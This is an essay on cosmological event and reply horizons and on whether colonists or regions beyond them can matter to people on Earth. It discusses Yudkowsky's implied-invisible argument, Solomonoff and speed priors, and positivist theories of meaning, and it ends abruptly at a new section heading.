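# Valuing people and regions beyond the cosmological event horizon

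## Cosmological horizons and what can be reached, seen or answered

In a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating, a spaceship can leave Earth and found a colony in a distant galaxy whose people can never send word home. By the time they settle, the space between them and Earth is growing too fast for any signal to cross it. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) used such a ship to ask whether it makes sense to believe in things that no observation can ever confirm. The example also raises the question of whether the colonists' fate can matter to somebody who stays behind, and on what basis. Any answer has to start from the physics, which determines who loses contact with whom, and when.

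The cosmological event horizon is the distance beyond which nothing that happens now can ever affect us and nothing we do now can ever have an effect. In the standard model of cosmology, it lies about 16.5 billion light years away. Colonists could lose contact with Earth without travelling that far, and telescopes already show many galaxies well beyond the horizon. "Beyond the horizon" therefore covers several different situations.

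### Distance and light in an expanding universe

Galaxies recede from one another, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. Cosmologists describe this as an expansion of space and track it with the scale factor, a(t), which is the size of space at time t relative to its size today. The scale factor was close to 0 at the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago, and is 1 now. The standard model includes a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that is the simplest form of "dark energy". As space grows, matter thins out but the density of this energy stays the same, so it comes to dominate and the growth of a(t) approaches an exponential, with lengths doubling every 12 billion years. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) assumes this model but warns that it is not settled science.

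Because the universe is expanding, the distance to a galaxy changes while a signal is on its way. Comoving distance corrects for this expansion. It is the ordinary ("proper") distance at a given time divided by the scale factor at that time, so galaxies that drift apart only because of the expansion keep roughly fixed comoving positions, like marks on a stretching rubber band. The scale factor is 1 today, so a galaxy's comoving distance equals its proper distance today. Systems held together by gravity, such as planets, galaxies and clusters of galaxies, do not stretch.

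The future light cone of an event contains everything that a signal from it could reach at the speed of light or slower, and the past light cone contains everything that could have affected it. In a space that did not expand, future light cones would widen forever, so any two places could eventually make contact. Accelerating expansion limits the comoving distance that light can cover. In a short time dt, light travels a proper distance of c·dt, where c is the speed of light, but a comoving distance of only c·dt/a(t), where a(t) is the scale factor. As the scale factor grows, light passes fewer galaxies each year than the year before. The total comoving distance that light can cover after setting out at time t is the integral of c/a from t to the infinite future, which is finite when a grows exponentially. For light leaving Earth now, it is 16.5 billion light years.

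Davis and Lineweaver, in *Expanding Confusion*, define the event horizon as the distance light can travel from a given time to the end of time. They also correct the common textbook mistake of placing the horizon where galaxies start to recede faster than light. That distance is nearer to us than the horizon, at about 14.4 billion light years on Ord's figures. Light sent today can still reach some galaxies beyond that distance, because the expansion carries the light along too.

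### Why the affectable and observable regions add up

Ord calls everything inside the event horizon the affectable universe, which holds about 20 billion galaxies. The observable universe is instead the region from which light could have reached us since the Big Bang, and it has a radius of 46.4 billion light years. This radius exceeds 13.8 billion light years because space kept expanding behind the light as it travelled. If we wait here indefinitely, light from farther away will keep arriving, but only from places within 62.9 billion light years, the radius of what Ord calls the eventually observable universe.

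The radii of the affectable and observable regions sum exactly to 62.9 billion light years because that is the comoving distance an unobstructed ray of light from the Big Bang would cover over all of time. Such a ray passing Earth today has already covered 46.4 billion light years, which is the present distance to the farthest visible matter, and has 16.5 billion still to go. The total stays constant, but the two radii change over time. The observable region's radius currently grows by about one light year per year, and the affectable region's shrinks by the same amount. About three galaxies a year therefore pass permanently out of our reach, so any delay in launching ships slightly reduces the number they could reach.

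Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the affectable universe is much smaller in volume than the observable universe. Fewer than 5 per cent of the galaxies we can observe are ones we could ever affect.

### The reply limit

People who send out a colony ship care whether they can affect its destination and whether the destination can later affect them. If a signal leaving here now can reach a galaxy, then a signal leaving that galaxy now can reach us. But news of what the ship did can only set out after the ship arrives. The event horizon shrinks in comoving terms during the voyage, and by the time the ship arrives it may be smaller than the distance the message has to cover.

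The reply limit is the greatest distance from which a traveller's report can still get back. Between now and the infinite future, light can cover another 16.5 billion light years of comoving distance, which the outward voyage and the reply must share. If the ship travels at practically the speed of light, each leg takes up half of that distance, so the limit is about 8.2 billion light years. Ord gives this figure and notes that explorers who pass the halfway mark can neither return home nor send a signal that gets there. A sphere of half the radius has one eighth of the volume, so we could reach the other seven eighths of the affectable universe but never hear back from it. By Ord's count, the inner sphere contains some 2 billion of the 20 billion affectable galaxies.

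Real ships would be slower. Ord shows that a craft which keeps up a constant fraction f of light speed covers, in any period, f times the comoving distance that light covers. Such a ship can eventually get as far as 16.5·f billion light years. To reach a distance d it uses up d/f of the allowance, and a reply at light speed then uses up d, so the reply limit is the distance at which

d/f + d = 16.5, which gives d = 16.5·f/(1 + f).

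The reply limit is thus 1/(1 + f) of the ship's maximum range, and the share of the reachable volume from which no report can ever return is 1 − 1/(1 + f)³. The table applies these formulas to three speeds. Ord states the light-speed radii, and the other numbers are calculated from his figures.

| Speed of ship (fraction of light speed) | Maximum range (billion light years) | Reply limit (billion light years) | Share of reachable volume that can never report |
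|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5 | 8.25 | 87.5% |
| 0.5 | 8.25 | 5.5 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 1.65 | 1.5 | 25% |

Slower ships can reach a much smaller region, so a smaller share of it is too distant for a reply ever to return. At a tenth of light speed, a civilisation could reach only a thousandth of the affectable volume, and the reply would travel ten times as fast as the ship, adding little to the total travel time. The formula also assumes that ships hold a constant speed. Because expansion slows anything that coasts, they would have to fire their engines continuously or break the journey into many hops. A ship that instead relied on expansion to slow down could lose up to half its range.

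A separate calculation by the astrophysicist Jeremy Heyl, in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, supports the limit at high speed. He considered a rocket that accelerates at the rate of gravity at the Earth's surface, which a human crew could endure. He gave its range in redshift, the proportion by which expansion has stretched a galaxy's light on its way to us, which is higher for more distant galaxies. The crew could reach a galaxy seen today at redshift 1.7 on a one-way trip, but could go no farther than redshift 0.65, half the comoving distance, if they meant to return or report their results. *Twin Paradox in de Sitter Spacetime* (2010) reaches a similar result for a universe that contains only a cosmological constant, where a traveller who accelerates away for too long can no longer get home.

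The crew's lifespan is not the obstacle, because time runs slowly aboard a very fast ship. Heyl found that a round trip to 99 per cent of the maximum distance would take the crew about a century, while 72 billion years would pass in the Milky Way. The outward leg would take only 11 billion of those years. The return would take the other 61 billion, when the ship would be only just gaining on the expansion of the universe.

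### Who can affect whom

With these distances in hand, the cases can be sorted by how far away they lie.

The first example is a colony in the Virgo cluster, the nearest large cluster of galaxies, some 50 million light years from Earth. It lies far inside the reply limit, so the colonists can report on their arrival and for a very long time afterwards. Nagamine and Loeb simulated the future of our surroundings in *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure* and found that Virgo will leave our event horizon about 88 billion years from now. Only what the colonists do before that date can, in principle, become known on Earth. The silence that follows will not show whether they have died out or are flourishing.

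A ship launched from here can reach a galaxy 12 billion light years away and found a colony there, but nothing that happens in the colony will ever affect us. The senders can receive messages from the early part of the voyage, before the ship passes the reply limit, but nothing sent later. Yudkowsky's puzzle begins with this case, which is the hardest one for anybody who ties value to experience, because the colonists' existence depends on the senders, who will never experience the result.

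Most of the galaxies in a deep photograph of the sky have affected us, since we are looking at their light, but we cannot affect them. Loeb calculated in *The Long-Term Future of Extragalactic Astronomy* that a signal sent today cannot reach any galaxy that we see at a redshift above about 1.8. We will keep receiving light that such galaxies emitted in the past, and so will see them grow somewhat older, but we will never see them as they are now. Loeb also calculated that, however long astronomers keep watching, they will see galaxies at redshifts between 5 and 10 only until those galaxies reach an age of 4 to 6 billion years. If people live in one of those galaxies now, we can neither help them nor find out that they exist.

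Beyond 62.9 billion light years, no signal sent at any time since the Big Bang can ever reach us, and none of ours can arrive there. Someone who flew to the edge of the affectable universe could eventually see places up to 79.4 billion light years from Earth, but on the way they would lose the ability to report back to us. None of our descendants will ever see anything beyond that distance. Cosmologists still generally believe that the pattern of galaxies continues there much as it does here, and they strongly suspect that the universe as a whole has no edge.

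### What the people at home see

Seen from Earth, a ship crossing the horizon would appear to slow down, redden and fade rather than vanish. If a ship stopped at a distant galaxy and sent home a radio pulse once a day, each pulse would have to cover the same comoving distance. Light covers comoving distance at the rate c/a, where a is the scale factor, so the interval between pulses on arrival would be one day multiplied by a(arrival)/a(departure), the factor by which space stretched while the pulse was travelling. If space doubled in size on the way, the daily pulses would arrive every two days. The same factor lengthens the wavelength of the light, shifting visible light toward the red, and the signal also grows fainter. For a galaxy at the present edge of the affectable universe, Ord puts the slowing at about a factor of three already.

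As the last possible moment for a successful message approaches, the ship's signals take longer and longer to arrive, without limit. A pulse sent a year before that moment arrives after a very long wait, one sent an hour before arrives far later, and one sent at the moment itself would take infinite time. The people who sent the ship therefore receive a finite record of its history, spread over an endless future. They see its clock slow down as it approaches a reading it never reaches. Loeb compares the effect to watching an object fall into a black hole, whose image also freezes and fades. While the ship is still travelling, its own speed adds to the reddening, but the crew notice nothing when they cross the horizon.

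The frozen image does not stay visible in practice. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman agree that an observer strictly needs infinite time to lose contact with a receding object, but they also calculate when its light becomes undetectable. The wavelength of the incoming light grows by a factor of about 5,000 every 150 billion years. After a little more than two trillion years, it has grown by a factor of more than 10⁵³. Even the most energetic gamma rays would then have wavelengths longer than the diameter of the horizon, and no possible instrument could register them. The smallest stars will still be shining then. Someone who cares about the colonists only while some trace of them is arriving would have to say how faint a trace can be and still count, since there is no sharp physical moment when contact ends.

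### The isolation of every group of galaxies

All galaxies that are not gravitationally bound to each other will eventually be separated in the same way. The event horizon settles at a proper distance of about 17.3 billion light years, while the distances between unbound galaxies keep doubling every 12 billion years, so even the nearest unbound galaxy eventually crosses it. By Ord's figures, the scale factor will be about 2,750 when the universe is 150 billion years old, and a galaxy now 6.3 million light years away will then be about 17.3 billion light years away. From roughly that time on, each gravitationally bound group or cluster will be isolated from the others.

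The Local Group consists of the Milky Way, Andromeda and about fifty smaller galaxies. Loeb's first paper assumed that the Virgo cluster would remain with us as well, but his later simulation with Nagamine found that it would not. The Local Group gets somewhat closer to Virgo in comoving distance, but the accelerating expansion pulls the two apart in proper distance. *Future Evolution of Cosmic Structure in an Accelerating Universe* (Busha, Adams and colleagues, 2003) confirmed the result with a simple criterion for what stays bound. Virgo has only about a hundredth of the mass it would need to hold on to the Local Group.

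Published dates for the isolation differ. Busha and colleagues estimate that typical clusters become isolated at a cosmic age of about 120 billion years and the Local Group at 175 billion. But they used a horizon of 12,600 megaparsecs, or about 41 billion light years, which is more than twice the distance at which Ord's horizon settles. With Ord's value, their dates would be some 15 billion years earlier (calculated here from their own rate of expansion), which brings the figure for the Local Group close to his 150 billion. The exact date matters little here, because contact between groups of galaxies is temporary everywhere. Even a colony well inside the reply limit will become as unreachable as the ship that never reported, if it lies outside the Local Group and lasts long enough.

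Within the groups, life could go on for trillions of years after that. Astronomers of that age will see no other galaxies. *The expanding universe* (2017) points out that the evidence for cosmic expansion will also have disappeared, so they will have to rely on ancient writings. If those writings survive, the astronomers can still have good reason to believe in billions of other inhabited galaxies, even though nothing in their own sky will be evidence for or against them.

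### World models and what a valuer cares about

Those astronomers would have a belief about distant galaxies they could not see, just as the people who launched the colony ship have beliefs about colonists they cannot see. Four terms help describe this situation. A world model is an agent's account of what exists and how it changes, which the agent uses to make predictions. An observable is a quantity in the model that the agent's senses or instruments can register, such as the strength of a radio signal. A latent variable is a quantity in the model that the agent infers but never registers directly. A friend's happiness is a latent variable, inferred from the friend's face and words, and so is the happiness of the colonists. A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that an agent tries to raise on average across the outcomes it considers possible, weighted by how probable it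 thinks they are.

In everyday life it seldom matters whether a utility function ranks outcomes by observables or by latent variables. Someone who wants a friend to be happy and someone who only wants to see the friend smile will mostly do the same things, and when they differ, later evidence can usually show it. The two kinds of ranking separate completely in the case of the ship beyond the reply limit. Suppose the colony will thrive if the senders pack a certain machine before launch and starve if they don't. After the ship passes the limit, nobody on Earth will ever observe a difference between the two cases. A utility function defined only on those observations values both outcomes equally and gives the senders no reason to pack the machine. A utility function defined on the colonists' welfare ranks thriving above starving, but that welfare appears only in the senders' world model. Another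 model might fit all their observations equally well while describing the colony differently or leaving it out.

Can what happens to such colonists matter to a valuer who stays behind? The same question applies to people who drift out of contact later and to regions that nothing we do can affect. If they can matter, their value to the valuer must be based on something. The predictions of some observer may be enough, whether at home, aboard the ship or in the distant galaxy. Otherwise the value has to depend on parts of a world model that the valuer's observations will never check.

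## The view that people beyond the horizon count because tested laws imply they exist

Yudkowsky argued that we may rely on the unchecked parts of a world model when they follow from laws we have checked elsewhere. If those laws imply that the colonists exist, then somebody who cares about people has the usual reasons to care about them. He argued at length for inferring the colonists' existence from tested laws, but said much less about why we should value them if they exist.

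### A photon sent into empty space

In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Yudkowsky starts with a simpler case than a colony ship, a single photon that you send toward one of the great voids between superclusters of galaxies, where you expect it to hit nothing. You can't catch up with it, because it moves at the speed of light. For roughly the first 11 billion years of its flight, a mirror in its path could still send it back to you. Once it passes this reply limit, nothing you ever observe will depend on whether it exists. Yudkowsky asks whether the photon disappears at that moment.

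Yudkowsky thinks a photon still exists after it crosses our cosmological event horizon. Every photon that anyone has studied obeys the same equations, and nothing in those equations makes photons vanish at a distance. You would have to add a law to make this one vanish. That law would have to refer to a particular observer, because every observer has a different horizon and the photon crosses them at different times.

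Yudkowsky also objects that a vanishing photon would violate the conservation of energy, but this objection is weaker. According to Scientific American's *Is the Universe Leaking Energy?*, conservation holds for individual photons even as expansion reddens their light, but energy becomes a subtle concept on cosmological scales. More fundamentally, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that physicists accept the conservation law because they have never found a violation, so if photons did vanish beyond the horizon, the law would be false. Citing the law against the vanishing photon therefore assumes what Yudkowsky wants to show. He still needs a way to compare hypotheses that make the same predictions in order to choose between a law without exceptions and a law with an exception that nobody will ever observe.

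### Why extra galaxies need memory but no code

The traditional guide is Occam's razor, the principle that we should not multiply entities beyond necessity. If "entities" means objects, the principle counts against distant colonists, and it would have counted against most of astronomy. Yudkowsky remembers reading, in a source he could not trace, that people once used it to argue against the idea that the Milky Way consists of millions of stars. The universe has repeatedly turned out to be bigger than people thought, so anyone who rejected a theory because it implied a bigger universe would have been wrong each time.

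Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised around 1960, measures simplicity differently. Each hypothesis is a computer program that prints a string of observations. A program p with a length of ℓ(p) bits has the weight 2^(−ℓ(p)), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The probability of observing a string x is then

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

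and the probability that the next bit will be a 1 is M(x1)/M(x). After each new observation, the programs that printed something else drop out and the others keep their relative weights.

Only the length of the program matters. Adding a billion galaxies to a program that simulates the universe takes more memory but no more code, because the same laws of physics apply to all of them. Yudkowsky makes the same point with Minimum Message Length, a closely related method. To tell someone how your model works, you write down its equations, and the length of that message doesn't depend on how much matter obeys them. If the equations fill 100 bits, there are 2^100 possible messages of that length, so your model starts with a probability of about 2^(−100) and needs about 100 bits of evidence.

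A program in which the photon vanishes needs extra code to delete it. If that code takes k bits, the program has 2^(−k) times the weight of the program without it, or about one millionth for k = 20. Both programs print the same observations, so no evidence can change this ratio.

Yudkowsky first thought that he believed in the photon only because its survival was the simpler assumption, but he then decided that this was not quite right. We assign probability to general laws, which we have tested, and the photon's continued existence follows logically from them. He calls this belief in the "implied invisible". An "additional invisible" is something that does not follow from tested laws, such as a collision between this particular photon and a speck of dust that we have no reason to believe happened. He would leave the probability of such claims where it was before anybody suggested them. A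 commenter described the procedure as having two stages, in which we first use induction to arrive at the laws and then use the laws to draw conclusions about photons.

This distinction limits what the senders of a colony ship can claim. Physics implies that the ship continues to exist, but not that the settlers survive the landing or enjoy their lives. The senders also need generalisations about engines, crops and human beings, which people have tested much less thoroughly than the laws that govern photons. The settlers' happiness can count as an implied invisible, but it is no more probable than the weakest generalisation it depends on.

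### Initial conditions and the observer's address

One commenter rejected the idea that extra particles add nothing to a hypothesis's complexity. The commenter argued that if you send a friend your physics program without the positions of the quarks, your friend cannot reproduce your predictions, so the positions are as much a part of the hypothesis as the laws. Another commenter replied that the data do count, after compression, but that the memory the program uses while it runs does not. Yudkowsky had similarly accepted in the essay that extra particles count if the model's predictions depend on their exact positions.

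The objection has little force against belief in colonists we sent ourselves. The senders know the ship's initial state because they built it, so their model needs no extra information to follow the ship past the reply limit. The objection has more force against belief in galaxies whose light has never reached us. A modeller can specify simple statistical conditions just after the Big Bang and let the program generate such galaxies, which keeps the description short. The model then implies that galaxies of familiar kinds exist there, but not who lives in them.

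A program also has to print what we observe, so it must contain directions for finding us within the universe it simulates. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argues that ever larger world models eventually lose all predictive power unless theorists add the observer's location. An extreme example is a short program that runs every possible program, a little of each in turn. It generates our universe along with all the others, so it predicts nothing until somebody specifies where to look. Hutter's remedy, as summarised in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014), is to minimise the sum

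length(theory of everything) + length(observer localisation).

Size therefore adds somewhat to the length of a description. Picking out one of N similar places takes up to log₂ N bits, or at most about 34 bits for the 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe. Doubling the number of galaxies adds at most one more bit. A colony in a galaxy that exists anyway adds almost nothing.

Hutter's point does weaken Yudkowsky's argument in another way. The law that deletes the photon seemed complex partly because it has to mention a particular observer. But if every program that predicts our observations must already contain our location, the deletion clause can refer to that location and may be quite short. A program with the clause is still longer than the same program without it, but the ratio 2^(−k) may be much less extreme than Yudkowsky jokingly suggests.

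### Charging for running time

Some people doubt that memory and running time should go unpenalized. A commenter on the 2008 essay suggested a penalty based on log*(memory). This may mean the iterated logarithm, which is the number of times one must take a logarithm to bring a number down to 1 or less. If so, the penalty would be tiny, since the iterated logarithm is at most 5 for any number up to 2^65,536.

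The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much larger one in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. He imagines a "Great Programmer" who computes all possible universes by the fastest available method but has limited resources, and he infers that universes are less probable the longer they take to compute. All the histories that the fastest method cannot compute within time t should together have a probability of 1/t. He calls the result the speed prior. To predict with it, one looks for programs that minimise the sum of their length in bits and the base-2 logarithm of their running time, so halving the running time has the same effect as saving one bit of code.

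By this measure, a program that skips everything that never reaches us could do better than one that computes the whole universe. If the instruction to skip takes k bits and cuts the running time by a factor of F, the time saved is worth log₂ F bits, so skipping is favoured when log₂ F is greater than k. If the universe contains a million times as much as we will ever see, the saving is worth about 20 bits. Skipping a single colony would save almost no time, so a favoured program would leave out the colonists only under a general rule that skipped everything we will never see.

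Yudkowsky could reply that a penalty on running time, like a penalty on size, would have counted against each enlargement of the known universe. But astronomers later saw those galaxies, so a program that computes only what reaches us would have included them too. The history of astronomy therefore gives no reason to prefer the larger program.

A stronger reply is to ask why running time should affect what exists. Schmidhuber's reason is that the programmer has limited computing resources, but no tested law implies that a programmer exists, so Yudkowsky would have to class the programmer as an additional invisible. Schmidhuber does make some predictions that could in principle be checked. Events that look random, such as the decay of a neutron, should follow from a short, fast algorithm, so the decays of widely separated neutrons might be connected. He acknowledged that there was no evidence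 for this and suggested that nobody had looked systematically.

The speed prior also has some mathematical support as a method of prediction. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016) showed that a variant of it can learn to predict any sequence whose probabilities a computer can estimate in polynomial time (roughly, efficiently). Computing the variant takes doubly exponential time, which is far too long in practice. Their result is about predicting observations, so it gives no reason to believe or disbelieve in people we will never observe.

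Somebody who accepts the speed prior also has a more immediate reason to doubt that the colony will ever exist. Schmidhuber calculates that the universe has a probability of at most 2^(−n) of lasting 2^n times as long as it has so far. On the standard model's figures, a ship travelling at almost the speed of light would take some 22 billion years to reach a galaxy 12 billion light years away. The universe would then be more than twice its present age, so the chance of it lasting until the ship arrives would be at most one half. But this doubt applies equally to Earth's distant future, so it gives no special reason to discount people beyond the horizon.

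### Programs that print only our observations

A program in Solomonoff's scheme succeeds if it prints the right observations. The scheme doesn't require us to believe that the program's internal states, including those that represent colonists, correspond to anything real. Some programming languages compute a value only when the output depends on it. In such a language, a program containing the full laws of physics would never calculate what happens in the colony, because nothing it prints depends on the colony. Whether the colony is simulated would then depend on the computer rather than on the hypothesis.

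Yudkowsky's distinction offers a partial reply. He believes in the equations, and they determine what happens to the colonists whether or not a machine works it out, just as the rules of arithmetic determine digits of pi that nobody has calculated. But this reply works only if the equations describe a world, which the objector doubts.

Müller (2017), in *Law without law*, does without that assumption. He represents an observer's state as a string of bits that encodes all of the observer's memory and current observations. His only postulate is that universal induction, the method behind Solomonoff's scheme, determines the chances of what the observer sees next. From this, without assuming an external world, he derives that observers will seem to live in one with simple probabilistic laws, and that an objective reality emerges as a statistical regularity in the long run. The mathematics that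 Yudkowsky uses to support belief in distant galaxies is therefore also compatible with a theory in which galaxies are not fundamental.

In another essay, *The Useful Idea of Truth* (2012), Yudkowsky gives a general reason to believe in something beyond one's own predictions. His beliefs determine what he expects to experience, but something else, which he calls reality, determines what he does experience. A man who steps off a cliff will fall even if he firmly believes that he can fly. Müller can agree that beliefs do not settle the outcome, because in his theory the chances that settle it are not anybody's degrees of belief. Yudkowsky's reply therefore makes it reasonable to believe in a world that includes the colonists, but it doesn't rule out Müller's alternative. However, anyone who treats the colonists as a mere calculating device has to explain why the feelings of a friend in the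 same room are different, since those are latent variables too.

### A simulator who deletes what we cannot see

Suppose our universe is a simulation whose operators save computing power by deleting whatever crosses our horizon. We would never notice. Does believing that the distant colonists exist commit us to believing that no simulator would do this?

The possibility that we live in a simulation whose operators delete whatever passes our horizon lowers the probability that the colonists exist, but it does not remove the reason to believe that they do. The probability that they exist is different from the probability that they exist *if* we are in a simulation. If s is the probability that we live in a simulation, and d is the probability that its operators, if there are any, delete what passes our horizon, then the probability that the colonists' ship escapes deletion is 1 − s·d. Someone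 who thinks that simulators would probably delete the ship (d = 0.8) but that we probably do not live in a simulation (s = 0.05) can still be 96 per cent confident that it continues to exist. The tested laws support this confidence only to the extent that nobody interferes with them.

A simulator who deleted whatever crossed a horizon would also have to choose whose horizon to use, because Earth crosses the crew's horizon just as they cross ours. One commenter asked whether people aboard the ship should worry that Earth will disappear during the journey. That worry is as reasonable as our worry that the ship will disappear, and a simulator interested in observers generally would have to keep the regions around all of them.

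### How words can refer to a ship nobody will see again

Some philosophers have held that a statement is meaningless unless its truth would make a difference to somebody's experience. If so, "the colonists are alive" might be meaningless. Yudkowsky (2012) argues against this view in *The Fabric of Real Things*, using the claim that on 22 March 2003 the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly arranged themselves into a chocolate cake. Nobody will ever be able to test this claim, but it seems clearly false and not meaningless.

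A commenter in *Seq Rerun No Logical Positivist I*, a discussion of one of Yudkowsky's earlier essays, pointed out that a positivist could agree. Experience supports the generalisation that cakes rarely assemble themselves, which implies that one probably did not do so in the Sun. Yudkowsky reasons about the photon in much the same way, so a positivist who allows such deductions has little reason to disagree with him about whether the colonists exist.

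Yudkowsky still wants to exclude empty statements. He invents a literature professor who teaches that certain authors are "post-utopian" because their writings show "colonial alienation", where the two terms connect only to each other. He suggests that a meaningful statement about our universe must concern things that we can find by tracing causes and effects, in either direction, from ourselves. We saw the shipyard, so we can trace the light in our eyes back to it and then trace forward to the ship it produced. Nobody on Earth observes the last part of the ship's journey, but we know the general law that governs this link because we have observed many other objects continue to exist while they travelled.

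The same method extends to places we could never have sent a ship. We can trace the light in our telescopes back to gas in the early universe, then forward to a galaxy that formed from it. From that galaxy we can trace back to gas that lay farther away, then forward again to another galaxy. If we repeat these steps enough times, we can refer to galaxies whose light will never reach us.

Several readers objected that causality belongs to our map of the world and not to the world itself. People use causal models because they have limited knowledge and want to predict the results of their actions. A being who already had a complete list of events would have no use for them. On this view, causes and effects cannot connect our words to the ship.

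One reply in the discussion was that even an omniscient being could describe the paths of all particles as a solution to local differential equations. In such equations, what happens at a point depends only on its immediate surroundings a moment earlier. Another commenter contrasted these with "elliptic" equations, in which a change at one boundary alters the solution everywhere at once. A universe with only elliptic laws would have no separate chains of causes to trace. So the local structure of our laws seems to be a fact about the world, even if the word "cause" belongs to our description. This commenter could not explain why causes come before effects when the fundamental equations work equally well in both directions of time. But Yudkowsky's method already runs in both directions, so it may need only a connected path between us and the ship. The objection is about whether we can form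 beliefs about the colonists, not about how much they would matter if they exist.

### From existence to value

In *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008), Yudkowsky asks whether setting up the colony would be worth a purely altruistic effort, for the sake of the people who would live there and be happy. He originally added this question as a note at the end, but the edited version has it in the main text. He leaves the answer to the reader. In *The Useful Idea of Truth*, he says only that we would not bother to send the ship if we expected it to blink out of existence.

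An altruistic reason to send the ship thus requires the sender to value the colonists' lives as well as believe that they will exist. Let p be the probability that the colonists will exist, V the value of their lives to the sender if they do, and c the value of what the sender gives up to send the ship. Sending the ship is worthwhile for their sake if p·V is greater than c. Yudkowsky's argument from tested laws supports a high p, but a reader who sets V at 0 can accept the whole argument and still decline to send the ship.

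The objections based on initial data, running time and a deleting simulator all reduce p in the formula. They may not change the decision, because the sender loses only c if the ship vanishes. Even if p were one half, the effort would be worthwhile as long as V was more than twice c. One commenter went further and proposed ignoring any model in which every action is equally good, since such a model cannot guide a choice. A world in which the ship vanishes is nearly such a model, although the sender would still do slightly better there by saving the effort.

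The objection about programs that print only our observations also affects value. Someone who regards the colonists as only internal states of a prediction device believes there is nobody to benefit, and so has no probability to multiply by V. A commenter took the related position that existence is a relation between things. On this view, the photon stops existing relative to us when it can no longer interact with us, and whether it exists relative to anything else is irrelevant. Another participant asked the commenter how he would answer Yudkowsky's question about the colony. Redefining "exist" does not settle that question, because the colonists can still interact with one another and the sender still has to decide whether to help them.

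A different commenter argued that V need not depend on observation. Suppose he puts a person in a black box that is programmed to torture them for 50 years and then destroy all the evidence. He will never observe the torture, but he still assigns a strongly negative value to it. He saw no essential difference between this and effects that cross the horizon. He also pointed out that we cannot interact with our own future selves. When we eat, we produce a future person who is no longer hungry, and when we act from compassion, we produce another person who feels better. We value both of these future states from the present, and he thought that some states we value may have no further contact with us.

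The sealed box is a useful test because it leaves out cosmology. Somebody who objects to the torture even though no trace of it will ever emerge cannot consistently dismiss the colonists just because they will never send a message. The cases differ because a rescuer could open the box during those 50 years, while nobody on Earth can help the colonists once the ship is beyond reach. But this difference affects what we can do later, and the senders decide before launch, when they can still pack whatever the colonists will need.

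The example shows that people do care about things they will never observe. The commenter described this as a fact about his own makeup and one of his stronger built-in drives. A reader who lacks the drive, or who thinks that the horror comes only from imagining the torture now, has not made a factual mistake that Yudkowsky's argument about tested laws could correct.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that caring about unobservable people also carries a risk. He imagines undetectable demons who, if we say the word "Niblick", will torture 3↑↑↑3 people somewhere we can never check. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation, and the result is far greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The demons are an additional invisible, so their probability is tiny. But the story takes only a few words to tell, which limits how small a probability Solomonoff's weighting can assign to it. If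 a valuer multiplies that probability by the number of victims and sets no upper bound on value, the demons could outweigh every ordinary concern. Yudkowsky admits that such cases break his rule in theory, though he could think of none in practice. The colony does not create this problem, because the reason for helping the colonists depends on tested laws that make their existence likely, not on an enormous value multiplied by a minute probability.

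## The view that what no one here can experience cannot matter

Someone can accept everything that tested laws imply about the colonists and still deny that their fate matters to anyone who stays on Earth, because nobody on Earth will ever experience it. This view deserves to be taken seriously for two reasons. First, experience corrects our concerns in ordinary life. A mother who worries about her son can phone him, and she stops worrying if he is well. Nothing can correct a concern for people beyond reach, so any story about invisible beings who need our help could lead us to feel it. Second, if the colonists' fate makes no difference to any life on Earth, it is hard to say what anyone on Earth gains or loses by it.

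People who hold this view may be making any of three claims. The claim about meaning is that a statement with no consequences for experience has no meaning, so "the colonists are happy" is neither true nor false. The claim about existence is that to exist is to interact with something, so colonists who can no longer affect us have stopped existing relative to us. The claim about value is that nothing can be good or bad for a person unless that person experiences it.

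### Whether statements about the colonists mean anything

The claim about meaning comes from the logical positivists, a movement that began in Vienna in the 1920s. Moritz Schlick, its founder there, gave the claim its best-known form: "The meaning of a proposition is the method of its verification." Nobody on Earth has a method of verifying that the colonists are happy, so the statement seems meaningless.

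Schlick himself would have disagreed. In *Meaning and verification* (1936), he held that a statement is meaningful if verifying it is logically possible, which means that we can describe the verification without breaking the rules of our own language. Calling a tower both 100 and 150 feet high breaks those rules. Verification need not be empirically possible, that is, compatible with the laws of nature. Schlick even allowed methods that would work only if light travelled faster than it does. A faster signal could bring news from the colony, so the statement that the colonists are happy passes his test.

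Schlick's own example was the far side of the moon, which nobody had seen at the time. He held that a statement about it has meaning because we can describe what a person standing there would see and touch, and that it would keep that meaning even if the laws of nature ruled out the journey. In *Unanswerable Questions* (1935), an essay for the journal *The Philosopher*, he asked whether a three-inch, fish-shaped piece of silver lies on the far side of the moon, and what Plato did at eight o'clock on the morning of his fiftieth birthday. He expected that nobody would ever know the answers, but he attributed this to our circumstances rather than to any fault in the questions.

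According to the introduction to a set of readings on *Logical Positivism*, the British philosopher A. J. Ayer rejected the demand for conclusive verification as too strict and asked only that some possible sense-experience be relevant to whether a statement is true. Statements about the colonists pass this test too. The known laws of physics allow a passenger to have experiences and prevent only news of them from getting back. The senders' own experiences are also relevant, since watching somebody load ten years of food gives them evidence that the colonists will eat.

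The statement would be meaningless only if meaning depended on what the speaker can observe from now on without leaving home. By that test, "The crew are well" would become meaningless on Earth once the ship passed the reply limit, though the crew could still say it meaningfully to one another. Schlick had two reasons to reject such a test. He thought that meaning comes from the rules of a language, which do not change when a ship crosses a boundary. He also denied that experience inherently belongs to a first person, and he approved of Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that immediate data "have no owner".

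Ayer also thought that moral statements are not really propositions and only express our feelings and evoke similar feelings in others. If so, "it would be good for the colony to thrive" is neither true nor false. But the same applies to "it would be good for my neighbour to recover", so the doctrine gives the sceptic no reason to treat colonists and neighbours differently. Ayer later lost faith in the book that made these ideas famous. According to *Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic* (2010), he said in 1979 that its most important defect was that "nearly all of it was false", although the article's own criticism is more that the book was too simple and aggressive.

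### Existence as a relation

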